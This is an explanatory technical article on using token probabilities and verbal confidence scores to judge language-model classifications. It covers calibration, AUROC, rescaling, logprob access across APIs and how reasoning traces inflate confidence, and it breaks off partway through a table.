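# Token-probability confidence in language models: commitment, correctness and the detection of confidently wrong classifications

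## What is a token probability, and how does it become a confidence score?

Token-probability confidence is a score for a language model's answer, taken from the model's output probabilities. A language model is a neural network that produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. At each step, the network gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. When the model is used as a classifier, its whole answer can be one word that names a category. The probability of that word looks like an estimate of how likely the category is to be right, and many developers use it that way, accepting answers with a high score and sending the rest to a person.

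A token probability is the chance that the model produces a particular token next. It measures commitment, or how strongly the model favors an answer, which can be as high for a wrong answer as for a right one.

Suppose a shop uses a language model to label each incoming message COMPLAINT or OTHER. The model gives the label COMPLAINT to messages that only thank the shop for a refund, such as "Thank you for sorting out the refund on my kettle so quickly". If that label has a score of 0.96, a filter that sends low-scoring messages to staff won't catch the mistake.

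### From token to logprob

For each token in its vocabulary the network computes a raw number, the logit. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. If $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The exponential makes every value positive, and the division makes the values add up to one for any input, including a message unlike anything in the training data. Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities, so a high probability means that the competing tokens got much lower logits in this context.

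Most software reports the natural logarithm of the probability, called the logprob. A logprob of 0 means a probability of 1, and more negative values mean less likely tokens. Suppose the shop's model returns −0.05 for COMPLAINT and −3.2 for OTHER. Their probabilities are $e^{-0.05} = 0.951$ and $e^{-3.2} = 0.041$, and the remaining 0.008 is shared among all the other tokens in the vocabulary.

It is better to store the logprob itself than a rounded percentage, because rounding can hide differences between scores. OpenAI's archived tutorial *Using logprobs* (2023) has a model sort news headlines. The label for a headline about a new smartphone has a logprob of 0.0 and the label for one about a mayor's transport plan has −0.0000003, but both print as 100.0%.

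Temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is, also changes these numbers, because the software divides every logit by the temperature before applying softmax. The shop's two labels differ by 3.15 in both logprobs and logits, because the softmax denominator cancels when one logprob is subtracted from the other. At a temperature of 2, the gap halves and COMPLAINT's share of the two-label total drops from 0.96 to 0.83. At 0.5, the gap doubles and the share rises to 0.998. The order of the labels never changes. At a temperature of 0, the software picks the top token.

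Interfaces can report logprobs from before or after this step. OpenAI's tutorial sets the temperature to 0 and still shows 97.23% for "Art" on a headline about a tennis champion in an orchestra, so its figures evidently come from before the step. Other software may differ, so it is worth checking before comparing scores from two systems.

### From token probability to label confidence

The shop allows only two answers, so it makes sense to ask what share of the probability on those two answers went to COMPLAINT. That is 0.951 / (0.951 + 0.041) = 0.959. This rescaled figure is the label confidence. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, give the general form. The raw score $c(y|x)$ of a label $y$ for an input $x$ is the product of the probabilities of the label's tokens, and the rescaled score divides it by the sum over all allowed labels:

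$$\hat{c}(y|x) = \frac{c(y|x)}{\sum_{y'} c(y'|x)}$$

Rescaling removes probability that has nothing to do with the choice between labels. Suppose the model gives COMPLAINT 0.50, OTHER 0.02 and the word "The" 0.48, because it might open with a full sentence. The raw score of 0.50 makes the model look undecided between the labels, but the label confidence is 0.96. Rescaling can also hide the fact that the model was unlikely to output either label. If COMPLAINT has 0.0005 and OTHER has 0.0001, the label confidence is still 0.83. A careful developer therefore also records the total probability on the allowed labels.

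Labels often take several tokens. If the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, splits COMPLAINT into COMP and LAINT, with probabilities of 0.96 and 0.99, the label's probability is 0.96 × 0.99 = 0.950, which equals the exponential of the summed logprobs. Some researchers average the logprobs instead, so that long labels don't score low merely because they are long. But averaging can understate uncertainty about the first token, because the later tokens of a word are usually near certain once the first is there. Together AI, a company that hosts open models, gives the example of " York" after "New", with a probability of about 0.999998. If the first token of a four-token label has probability 0.6 and the other three are certain, the product is 0.6, but the exponential of the average logprob is 0.88.

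A model can also divide a label's probability among spelling variants, because "COMPLAINT", "Complaint" and "COMPLAINT" with a space in front are different tokens. If "COMPLAINT" gets 0.60, "Complaint" 0.30 and "OTHER" 0.05, a program that looks only for the exact capitals computes 0.60 / 0.65 = 0.92, whereas adding the variants first gives 0.90 / 0.95 = 0.95. The variants also crowd out other labels when an interface returns only the few most probable tokens. In OpenAI's tutorial, the interface returns the top two. For the smartphone headline, both are variants of "Technology", so the output gives no probability for Politics, Sports or Art.

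Xie and colleagues requested the top 20 tokens and set the probability of all others to zero. That is harmless for most purposes, but whenever the rival label is missing from the top 20, the label confidence becomes exactly 1.0, and all such cases tie. It is better to put an upper bound on the missing label's probability than to assume it is zero. If the returned probabilities add up to 0.99, the missing label can have at most 0.01.

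### Label first, label last, or a written figure

Where the label stands in the answer changes what its probability means. If the model must give the label at once, the score is the probability of the label given the message and the instructions. Many current models first generate a reasoning trace, a stretch of text that precedes the final answer. The label then follows a text that may already name it, and the score is the probability of the label given the message and that one trace. A second run would bring a different trace and a different score. The probability of label $y$ given the message $x$ alone is an average over all possible traces $r$:

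$$P(y|x) = \sum_r P(r|x)\,P(y|x,r)$$

A single call returns only one $P(y|x,r)$, which tends to be high whether or not the label is right.

The format of the answer can cause the same issue. Circo (2026), in *How Confident are AI Classifiers About Their Own Confidence?*, had a model fill in a form with a category code, a reason of at most ten words and a confidence figure, in that order. If the reason had come before the code, the code's probability would have depended on the written reason.

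Circo's third field is an example of verbal confidence, a figure that the model writes out as text. The digits of "95%" are ordinary tokens from the same softmax as every other token, and nothing in the computation ties them to the probability of the label. A model can give COMPLAINT a token probability of 0.999 and then write "80%" as its confidence. Verbal confidence has the practical advantage of working through any interface that returns text.

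### Calibration and discrimination

The usefulness of any of these scores depends on two properties. The first is calibration, which is how closely the confidence matches the observed share of correct answers. If 100 messages each have a label confidence of about 0.95 and 80 of the labels are right, the scores are too high by about 0.15.

The usual summary of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). An evaluator sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size. For example, Circo asked gpt-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, to identify the injured body part in 500 short medical narratives. The token probabilities were as follows.

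| Token probability | Cases | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4–0.5 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| 0.5–0.6 | 10 | 0.20 | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| 0.6–0.7 | 13 | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.11 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 15 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.08 |
| 0.8–0.9 | 24 | 0.62 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 434 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.07 |

The ECE is (4 × 0.21 + 10 × 0.37 + 13 × 0.11 + 15 × 0.08 + 24 × 0.25 + 434 × 0.07) / 500 = 0.087. The same sum for the verbal confidence figures in Circo's test gives 0.043, so they were better calibrated on this sample. A reliability diagram plots the same information, with mean confidence on the horizontal axis, accuracy on the vertical axis, and perfect calibration along the diagonal. The top bin here sits at (0.99, 0.92), seven percentage points below the diagonal.

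ECE depends on how the cases are binned. Circo's bins have equal width, and 87% of the cases fall into the last one, where over- and underconfident answers can cancel out. Xie and colleagues use ten bins with equal numbers of cases, which divides the high-confidence cases among more bins. ECE values from the two schemes are not comparable.

The second property is discrimination, meaning how well a score ranks correct answers above wrong ones, whatever its absolute values. It is usually measured by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. If three correct labels score 0.99, 0.96 and 0.80, and two wrong ones score 0.97 and 0.60, the correct label scores higher in four of the six possible pairs. The AUROC is therefore 4/6, or about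 0.67, compared with 0.5 for chance. Both of the other pairs involve the wrong label at 0.97, and a refund message in the shop's inbox that received a wrong label with a similarly high score would lower the AUROC in the same way. Rescaling over the allowed labels can also improve discrimination, with Xie and colleagues reporting AUROC gains of up to 33.1% over the raw probability.

A score can rank answers well but be poorly calibrated, or the reverse. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, Xie and colleagues measured fairly similar AUROCs for the open model Qwen3-4B (0.803) and GLM4-9B (0.833), but their ECEs were 0.196 and 0.025. With labelled examples, a developer can often repair calibration by mapping each score to the accuracy observed at similar scores. Circo fitted such a mapping, a step function that never decreases, on the same 500 cases, and it changed a token probability of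 0.85 to 0.61. He says he would validate it on separate cases before using it. Because this kind of mapping never reverses the order of two answers, it cannot move a confident error below a less confident correct answer.

Most developers want the score for selective classification, in which the system accepts answers above a threshold and leaves the rest to a person or a stronger model. A threshold of 0.9 on Circo's token probabilities would accept 434 of 500 answers (87%) at 92% accuracy, but the accepted answers would include about 35 of the 66 wrong ones. The same threshold on verbal confidence would let through only about five wrong answers, but it would accept just 239 answers in total. *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* (Dong, 2025) describes a variant that uses the gap between the top two logprobs. In its example, "Neutral" has a logprob of −0.0214 and "Positive" has −4.8219, a gap of 4.80,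 or odds of about 120 to 1.

### How coarse verbal confidence is

A threshold is useful only if scores fall on both sides of it, and verbal confidence leaves few places to set one because models tend to repeat the same few values. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, asked the open model Qwen3-32B to label the 872 film-review sentences of the SST-2 test set as positive or negative and to add a confidence from 0 to 100. The model used only eight distinct values, and more than half of its answers had a confidence of exactly 95%. Across four datasets, the five most common values in each dataset made up 92% of its scores. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the share was 96%. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may spread their scores differently.

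Widely spaced confidence thresholds are a drawback in selective classification. If the system rejects the least confident 23.6% of the SST-2 answers, the rest are 97.9% accurate. Anyone who needs 98% accuracy must use the next available threshold, which rejects 39.7%.

The remedy that Merdjanovska and colleagues propose is to use the probabilities of the digits and not just the digits that the model happened to write. The score is the expected value of the tens digit plus that of the units digit:

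$$10\sum_{k=1}^{9} k\,t_k \;+\; \sum_{k=1}^{9} k\,u_k$$

Here $t_k$ is the probability that the tens digit is $k$, and $u_k$ is the probability that the units digit is $k$. If the tens digit is 9 with probability 0.7 and 8 with probability 0.3, it contributes 87. If the units digit is 5 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise, it adds 4. The score is then 91, whereas the plain text would read 95. The formula treats the two digits as independent, but the model's units digit depends on the tens digit already written. An exact calculation would need a separate run of the network for each possible tens digit. Merdjanovska and colleagues accept the approximation because the tens digit dominates the result.

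On SST-2, the number of distinct values rose from 8 to 630, and reaching 98% accuracy now required rejecting only 28.1% of the answers. The average gains over all four datasets are smaller. AUARC in the table below is the area under the accuracy-rejection curve, which plots accuracy on the accepted answers against the share rejected. Cost is relative to asking for the label alone.

| Score (Qwen3-32B) | AUROC | ECE | AUARC | Cost |
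|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 0.482 | 0.223 | 0.652 | 1.0× |
| Token probability of the label | 0.623 | 0.283 | 0.723 | 1.0× |
| Verbal confidence | 0.661 | 0.235 | 0.713 | 1.7× |
| Verbal confidence, digits weighted | 0.670 | 0.234 | 0.736 | 1.7× |
| Verbal confidence, two guesses | 0.689 | 0.202 | 0.731 | 2.3× |
| Verbal confidence, mean of four samples | 0.678 | 0.238 | 0.734 | 6.8× |
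| Agreement rate, four samples | 0.573 | 0.296 | 0.683 | 4.0× |

Weighting the digits adds 2.3 points of AUARC over plain verbal confidence with no extra compute, and it matches the mean of four samples with a quarter of the compute. It barely improves calibration. Asking the model for its two best guesses, each with a confidence score, still does better on AUROC and ECE. A low ECE can be misleading, though. In the first row, random numbers between 0 and 1 got a lower ECE than five of the six real scores, even though they ranked right and wrong answers no better than chance.

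The agreement rate, the share of repeated samples that give the majority answer, is coarser still. With four samples and two labels, it can only be 0.5, 0.75 or 1. Merdjanovska and colleagues found that researchers often compute AUARC by drawing straight lines between the few points that such a score provides, which assumes thresholds that do not exist. Computed this way, the agreement rate had the highest AUARC of five scores, at 0.808. With steps instead, it fell to 0.683, the lowest of the five. The label's token probability stayed at 0.723 with either method because its values lie close together.

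### Which interfaces return logprobs

Digit weighting and label confidence both need logprobs, and access to them has narrowed. For OpenAI's current models, *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the logprob parameters from a request unless the reasoning effort is "none". GPT-6 Astra, the flagship, and GPT-6.1 Sol do not offer that setting, so they return no logprobs. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do offer it, and the restriction does not apply to them when reasoning is off.

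A request for logprobs can fail even when it is permitted. In the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, developers tested GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 with reasoning off. They got the logprob of the chosen token, but from GPT-5.2 onwards, requesting two or more alternatives could cause a server error. Rescaling the chosen token's probability requires those alternatives.

Google opened logprobs to developers on its Vertex AI platform in July 2025, and Dong's guide from that month described up to 20 alternatives per token. The newer Gemini models no longer return them. J_Kvt asked on Google's developer forum whether this was a bug, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, and was told that the system was working as intended and that the 3.X models had stopped returning logprobs. J_Kvt could still get them from Gemini 2.5 Flash, but a user in another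 thread, *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, reported losing them on 2.5 as well.

Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* lists the two logprob parameters as "Ignored" in its layer for software written for OpenAI's interface. The layer accepts both parameters, and most unsupported fields raise no error. Merdjanovska and colleagues used Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service and could not get token probabilities there either, so their results have no token-probability row for Claude.

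Open models are the dependable way to get token probabilities. Together AI returns logprobs with up to 20 alternatives, but warns that a 0.7 from one model does not mean the same as a 0.7 from another. Developers can also run an open model on their own machines, where they can read the label's probability even with reasoning switched on. When Merdjanovska and colleagues did this with Qwen3-32B, the AUROC of the label's token probability fell from 0.623 without reasoning to 0.529 with it, close to chance.

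## What does a high token probability mean, and how well does it predict correctness?

The shop's model gives COMPLAINT a label confidence of 0.96 on a message that only thanks the staff for a refund. The number that software reports is the output probability, which is the chance that the model produces COMPLAINT when it samples an answer at a temperature of 1. A reader might mistake it for the data frequency, which is the share of similar texts in the model's training data that continue with COMPLAINT, or for the chance of being right, which is the share of messages like this one that really are complaints. How close the output probability comes to the other two depends on how developers trained the model and on how much the shop's messages resemble the training data.

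### Why log loss ties the score to the data

A language model first learns by predicting each next token in a very large body of text. The training penalty, called log loss or cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose the training data contain 100 messages that the model cannot tell apart, with COMPLAINT after 80 of them and OTHER after 20. If the model gives COMPLAINT a probability of $q$, its average loss is

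$$L(q) = -0.8\ln q - 0.2\ln(1-q)$$

The loss is 0.59 at $q = 0.6$, 0.50 at 0.8, 0.64 at 0.95 and 0.93 at 0.99. It is lowest at exactly 0.8, where the output probability equals the data frequency. Raising $q$ from 0.8 to 0.99 lowers the loss a little on the 80 complaints and raises it much more on the other 20.

The same holds for any number of possible answers. Xie and colleagues explain that the average log loss equals a constant plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the data and the model, a measure of mismatch that is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Supervised fine-tuning, in which developers continue training on example answers, uses the same loss, so it also moves the model's distribution toward that of its training data.

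However, training with log loss does not guarantee that the score matches the chance of being right. A label's frequency in the training data matches that chance only if the training labels are correct and new messages come in the same mix as the old ones. If clerks had labelled every message containing the word "refund" as COMPLAINT, a model that learned perfectly from their labels would give COMPLAINT a probability near 1 even for a message thanking the company for a refund.

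### From tokens to meanings

A label is one fixed word, but a model can phrase most other answers in many ways. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) asked whether log loss also calibrates a model over meanings. For each question, they sampled 50 answers, grouped those with the same meaning (so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one) and used the largest group's share as the confidence. This is the agreement rate, measured over meanings instead of exact wording. A model is semantically calibrated if, among questions where the largest group has a 70% share, that group is right 70% of the time.

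Their explanation starts with a model that fails this test because, on some set of questions, it puts 70% of its probability on one meaning but is right only 60% of the time. If all the other meanings count as a single alternative, its log loss is 0.696 per question, and lowering the 70% to 60% would reduce the loss to 0.673. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of this kind would reduce its loss. They then assume, with only partial proof, that training on log loss finds any improvement that is easy to learn.

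An adjustment like this has to begin with the first token, before the model has written its answer, so the model needs some internal estimate of how its answers will divide among different meanings. Calibration should therefore emerge if developers trained the model with log loss, the questions resemble the training data, and the model can predict the spread of its own answers before it starts to write. A classifier that gives its label immediately meets the last condition easily, because its first-token probabilities already are that spread.

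More than 650 tests on Qwen, Gemini, Mistral and Llama models fit this account. Base models, which are trained only to predict text, were nearly all well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, and small ones did about as well as large ones. When base models reasoned step by step on math problems, they were poorly calibrated and underconfident. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the most common final answer was almost always right but appeared in well under 100% of the samples.

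### How preferences and rewards loosen the tie

Nearly all current chat models go through further training that does not use log loss. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers and the training raises the probability of those that earn a reward. In the example of the 100 messages, with a reward of 1 for the right label and 0 for the wrong one, the expected reward is

$$0.8q + 0.2(1-q) = 0.2 + 0.6q$$

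This keeps growing until $q$ reaches 1, so the model gets the most reward by always answering COMPLAINT. The reward doesn't penalize it for being certain about the 20 messages it gets wrong. Developers can limit the effect by adding a penalty for drifting from the starting model, but nothing in the reward itself keeps $q$ at 0.8.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. Its loss depends on how much this training has raised the probability of the preferred answer relative to that of the rejected one. If the same answer is preferred every time, widening the gap always lowers the loss, so here too the probabilities drift towards 0 and 1.

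Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of the open model Mistral-7B. The base model and the supervised fine-tuned version were fairly well calibrated, but the version that had also gone through DPO was significantly miscalibrated. Xie and colleagues trained three copies of Qwen3-4B-Instruct on the same examples with different methods. The averages below cover four classification tasks and three tasks in which the model judged its own written answer.

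| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |

The starting model had already been through reinforcement learning, so the comparison mainly shows that further training with log loss can repair calibration. Reinforcement learning and DPO improved the ECE slightly, which Xie and colleagues attribute to higher accuracy, because it narrows the gap when confidence is already near 1. The examples came from the training portions of the same benchmarks, so a shop whose messages differ from its fine-tuning data should expect a smaller improvement than the reported fall in ECE to 0.034.

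On CommonsenseQA, the starting model had a mean confidence of 1.000 in the fourth-lowest of ten confidence bins but was right 66% of the time. After supervised fine-tuning, the fourth-lowest bin had a mean confidence of 0.831 and an accuracy of 84%.

### Poor calibration, useful ranking

Wrong answers can still score slightly lower than right ones even when training pushes every score towards 1. Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh tested this on 15 chat models, from Falcon 7B to GPT-4o, in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* (2024). They asked each model 21,407 multiple-choice questions from five benchmarks, using two phrasings, and recorded the probability of the answer letter. Most of the models gave probabilities above 0.95 even where they were right only 60% of the time.

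More accurate models were no better calibrated, with a correlation of −0.07 between accuracy and calibration error. But their probabilities were better at separating correct answers from incorrect ones, with a correlation of 0.81 between accuracy and AUROC. Falcon 7B answered 29% of the questions correctly and had an AUROC of 0.525, compared with 87% and 0.842 for GPT-4o. The trend had exceptions, such as Mixtral 8x7B, which was more accurate than Llama 3.0 8B (69% against 59%) but had a lower AUROC (0.60 against 0.71).

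A developer can use such a ranking without fixing the calibration, by choosing a threshold on a few labelled examples and abstaining below it. Plaut and colleagues used 20 questions to choose theirs. They gave one point for a right answer, zero for an abstention and minus two for a wrong answer. On a scale where 100 means every answer is right, the threshold raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's score from 2.5 to 27.9. GPT-4o, which made fewer mistakes without it, improved only from 59.9 to 61.4.

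Xie and colleagues found a similar mixture of overconfidence and useful ranking in newer models. On their four classification tasks, the rescaled label confidence of five open models had AUROCs between 0.68 and 0.86. Sorting news articles into four topics, the task closest to the shop's, had the lowest AUROC for four of the five models. Gemma-3-12B reached only 0.68 on it.

The benefit of rescaling also varies. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, rescaling raised Gemma-3-4B's AUROC from 0.457 to 0.788 but lowered Qwen3-30B's from 0.796 to 0.778.

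### Correctness or the decision to answer?

A score can predict whether the model's answer is correct, and also what the model will do with that answer. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, measured both kinds of prediction on the same questions. The design follows experiments in which a rodent makes a choice and then either waits for a reward or gives up and starts a new trial.

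In the first stage, a model answers a multiple-choice question. Then, in a separate call, it sees the question and its answer and rates how likely the answer is to be correct, either on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain" or as a number from 0 to 100. In the second stage, the model sees its answer again and decides whether to show it to a user or abstain. The first-stage prompts do not mention this decision. The logprob score is the label confidence of the chosen option, with a temperature fitted on other questions to improve calibration.

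For each score, Kumaran computed one AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones and another for telling abstentions from released answers. The difference is the decision–truth gap:

$$\Delta = \text{AUROC}_{\text{abstention}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{correctness}}$$

Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen3 235B each took two tests without reasoning, giving eight combinations of model and test. The tests were a four-option version of SimpleQA, which covers factual knowledge, and a set of ten-option science and math questions from MMLU-Pro.

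| Score | AUROC for correctness | Median gap | Range of gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal confidence, ten steps | 0.53–0.65 | +0.13 | +0.05 to +0.26 |
| Verbal confidence, 0–100 | 0.51–0.68 | +0.20 | −0.05 to +0.25 |
| Calibrated logprobs | 0.62–0.80 | +0.02 | −0.06 to +0.14 |

The median for the 0–100 scale excludes Gemma 4 on MMLU-Pro, where more than 98% of the figures were 100. Verbal confidence was better at predicting whether the model would release an answer than whether the answer was right, while logprobs predicted both about equally well.

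Verbal confidence could show this gap even if it were only a rough estimate of correctness. If a model abstained whenever its estimate fell below 60%, the estimate would predict abstention perfectly but correctness only roughly. Kumaran therefore used a linear regression to remove the part of verbal confidence that logprobs accounted for. If verbal confidence were only a noisy estimate of correctness, the remainder should be noise. On the ten-step scale, the remainder still predicted abstention, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but predicted correctness no better than chance, with a median of 0.49. In the reverse test, the part of the logprob score that verbal confidence did not account for predicted both, with medians of 0.69 for correctness and 0.63 for abstention.

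This test uses logprobs as an imperfect proxy for the model's evidence about the answer. Kumaran also controlled for whether the answer was correct and, on SimpleQA, for the question's difficulty. Verbal confidence still predicted abstention in most cases.

The standard abstention prompt included a warning that some questions had no correct option and advice to play safe. Without the warning, GPT-4o's abstention rate on SimpleQA fell from 72% to 35%, but the ten-step scale still had a larger gap than logprobs in all eight combinations.

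Kumaran then examined the activations of Gemma 4 just after it had answered, before it received the abstention prompt. A simple classifier trained on these activations predicted whether the model would abstain with an AUROC of 0.94, but predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.66. Kumaran also found a direction in the activations that correlated with verbal confidence but not with logprobs. Shifting the activations towards the low-confidence end of this direction during the second stage made the model abstain more often. Shifting them along a direction specific to logprobs also changed the abstention rate, so both signals can influence the decision.

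These results are the strongest evidence against the blanket claim that logprobs measure only commitment. Kumaran uses "committing" to mean deciding to release an answer that already exists, which is different from the preference behind a token probability. In these four models, that preference carried some information about correctness, but even an AUROC of 0.80 means that the wrong answer scores higher in one out of five pairs of right and wrong answers. Logprobs also don't always predict correctness better than verbal confidence does, since Merdjanovska and colleagues found the reverse for Qwen3-32B.

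The case for logprobs is weaker in reasoning models. Kumaran tested Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2 Think, GPT-oss-120B and Qwen3 235B with reasoning on, using four benchmarks. Verbal confidence had a positive gap in 15 of the 16 combinations, but logprobs were available for only seven, all from Gemini and Qwen. Kumaran obtained them in different ways:

- On SimpleQA and MMLU-Pro, Kumaran cut the reasoning trace at 95% of its length, asked for an immediate answer and read the option probabilities.
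- On SuperGPQA-hard, a set of expert-level questions, the models had often not settled by that point, so the reading came after the full trace. For Gemini, this raised the AUROC from about 0.52 to 0.58.
- On Humanity's Last Exam, which has free-text answers, Kumaran computed one figure from the logprobs of Gemini's answer and converted it to a probability with a fitted curve.

Verbal confidence ranked answers by correctness better than logprobs did in four of the seven combinations. Kumaran attributes this to a reasoning model's uncertainty being spread over the whole trace, so that a measurement at one point captures little of it. Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026) likewise point out in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* that the tokens of a final answer can have high probability even when the reasoning before them is wrong.

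### What a benchmark average leaves open

An average over several benchmarks can hide a score's poor performance on one of them. In tests by Plaut and colleagues, AUROCs were much lower on WinoGrande, a test of commonsense reasoning, than on the other benchmarks, although accuracy was comparable. Ma and colleagues found that a calibration mapping, which corrects the scores, often worked unevenly when it was fitted on one set of math problems and applied to others.

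The same can happen within a single benchmark or inbox. Nakkiran and colleagues define calibration relative to a particular set of questions, so a model can be calibrated over all of the shop's messages but badly calibrated on those about refunds. A good AUROC for the whole inbox also doesn't show whether wrong labels on thank-you notes score lower than correct labels on other messages.

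## How does reasoning before the label raise its probability whether or not it is right?

Most reasoning traces name or clearly imply an answer before they end, so the model has little left to decide when it writes the label. Suppose the shop's model reads a thank-you note and writes "The kettle was faulty and the customer needed a refund, so this is a complaint." COMPLAINT may then get a probability of 0.99, but that mostly shows that the label matches the sentence before it.

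### The sum over traces

The probability of a label $y$ given only the message $x$ is the sum of $P(r|x)\,P(y|x,r)$ over all traces $r$, but a single run gives only $P(y|x,r)$ for one trace. Suppose 60% of the traces for a message end in COMPLAINT and 40% in OTHER, and each trace gives its own label a probability of 0.99 and the other label 0.01. The sum for COMPLAINT is 0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.598. Yet the label in every run has a probability of 0.99, whether it is COMPLAINT, as in about 60% of runs, or OTHER, as in the rest.

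On average, a single run can only overstate the summed probability. Within any trace, the top label is at least as probable as any label that someone names in advance, so the same holds for the averages:

$$\sum_r P(r|x)\,\max_{y} P(y|x,r) \;\ge\; \max_{y} P(y|x)$$

The left side is the average confidence of single runs (0.99 in the example), and the right side is the highest summed probability (0.598). They are equal only if the same label has the highest probability in every trace.

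A developer can't list every trace but can estimate the sum by running the message several times and averaging the probability of COMPLAINT. With ten runs, the standard error in this example is about 0.15. Each trace puts nearly all the probability on its own label, so the share of runs that answer COMPLAINT is almost the same as the average and doesn't require logprobs.

Summing over traces only removes the effect of which trace the model happened to write. Suppose 98% of the traces for a refund message end in the same wrong label, COMPLAINT, which has probability 0.99 after those traces and 0.01 after the rest. The sum is then 0.98 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.970, and more runs will not make the error look less certain. The sum also differs from the probability COMPLAINT would get if the model answered without reasoning first, because a direct answer does not depend on any trace.

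### Reasoning also damages the ranking

Reasoning makes the scores too high, which a developer could correct with labelled examples, but it also makes them worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, measured this in vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They ran Gemma3-4B, InternVL3-9B and two sizes of Qwen3-VL, with and without an instruction to reason step by step.

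Their main measure is the prediction rejection ratio (PRR). An evaluator removes answers one by one, starting with the least confident, and plots the error rate as the removals continue. A perfect score would remove all the wrong answers first, and a random one would remove right and wrong answers alike. The PRR compares the area between each curve and the random baseline:

$$\text{PRR} = \frac{\text{area between the score's curve and the random curve}}{\text{area between the perfect curve and the random curve}}$$

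A PRR of 1 means a perfect ranking, 0 means no better than random, and a negative value means worse than random. The ratio depends little on how many answers are wrong, so it can be used to compare two conditions with different accuracy.

The table shows the results for Qwen3-VL-8B. The task in Oxford-IIIT Pet is to identify the breed of a cat or dog. OK-VQA has questions that require outside knowledge, MMMU-Pro-Vision has expert-level questions, and MathVista has math problems with figures. The token probability is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens, and the agreement rate comes from ten runs. In each cell, the value without reasoning comes first.

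| Test | Accuracy | PRR, token probability | PRR, agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford-IIIT Pet | 79.3% → 76.2% | 0.710 → 0.231 | 0.525 → 0.264 |
| OK-VQA | 55.9% → 52.1% | 0.525 → 0.241 | 0.436 → 0.478 |
| MMMU-Pro-Vision | 38.1% → 46.0% | 0.450 → 0.123 | 0.107 → 0.434 |
| MathVista | 63.6% → 70.4% | 0.432 → 0.219 | 0.345 → 0.684 |

The PRR of the token probability fell on all four tests, even where reasoning improved accuracy, and it also fell on every test for the other three models. The most extreme case was Qwen3-VL-32B on Oxford-IIIT Pet, where it fell from 0.644 to 0.010. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, which reasons without being instructed to, reached 80.3% accuracy on MathVista with a PRR of only 0.011. It lost less on MMMU-Pro-Vision, where its PRR was 0.357.

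Welch and colleagues recommend the agreement rate because it stays reliable under reasoning. Its PRR rose for all four models on three of the tests, but fell for all four on Oxford-IIIT Pet, the test most like the shop's task, with a fixed set of labels and little to work out. For Qwen3-VL-8B, asking for the breed directly gave higher accuracy than reasoning first, and the token probability of the direct answer gave a much better ranking than either score did after reasoning. The choice is harder with Qwen3-VL-32B, because reasoning raised its accuracy on the same test from 82.2% to 86.4%.

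Reasoning affected calibration differently from ranking. It raised the ECE of the token probability in 13 of 16 combinations of model and test, and lowered the ECE of the agreement rate in all 16. On Oxford-IIIT Pet, Qwen3-VL-8B's agreement rate became better calibrated (its ECE fell from 0.143 to 0.103), but its ranking got worse.

### Implicit answer conditioning

Welch and colleagues attribute the damage to implicit answer conditioning. As a reasoning trace converges on a conclusion, it makes the tokens that state that conclusion increasingly probable before the model produces any of them. To observe this on MathVista, they cut Qwen3-VL-8B's traces at successive points, inserted the tag that opens the answer, and measured the probability of the model's eventual answer. This probability rose at nearly the same rate for right and wrong answers.

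Raising every score by the same amount would not change their ranking, but probabilities cannot go above 1. If a right answer at 0.90 and a wrong one at 0.60 both rise to about 0.99, small differences unrelated to correctness can determine which scores higher.

One such difference is how often the trace mentions the answer. On OK-VQA, answers mentioned more often had higher token probabilities, even among wrong answers. Trace length does not explain this, because confidence was lower after longer traces.

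Welch and colleagues then tested the effect of mentions directly. They took the 3,900 OK-VQA questions for which Qwen3-VL-8B's trace contained its final answer, replaced every exact occurrence of the answer there with a placeholder, and recomputed that answer's probability. As a control, they replaced the same number of random tokens. They repeated the test on MathVista.

| Condition | PRR on OK-VQA | PRR on MathVista |
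|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 0.498 | 0.522 |
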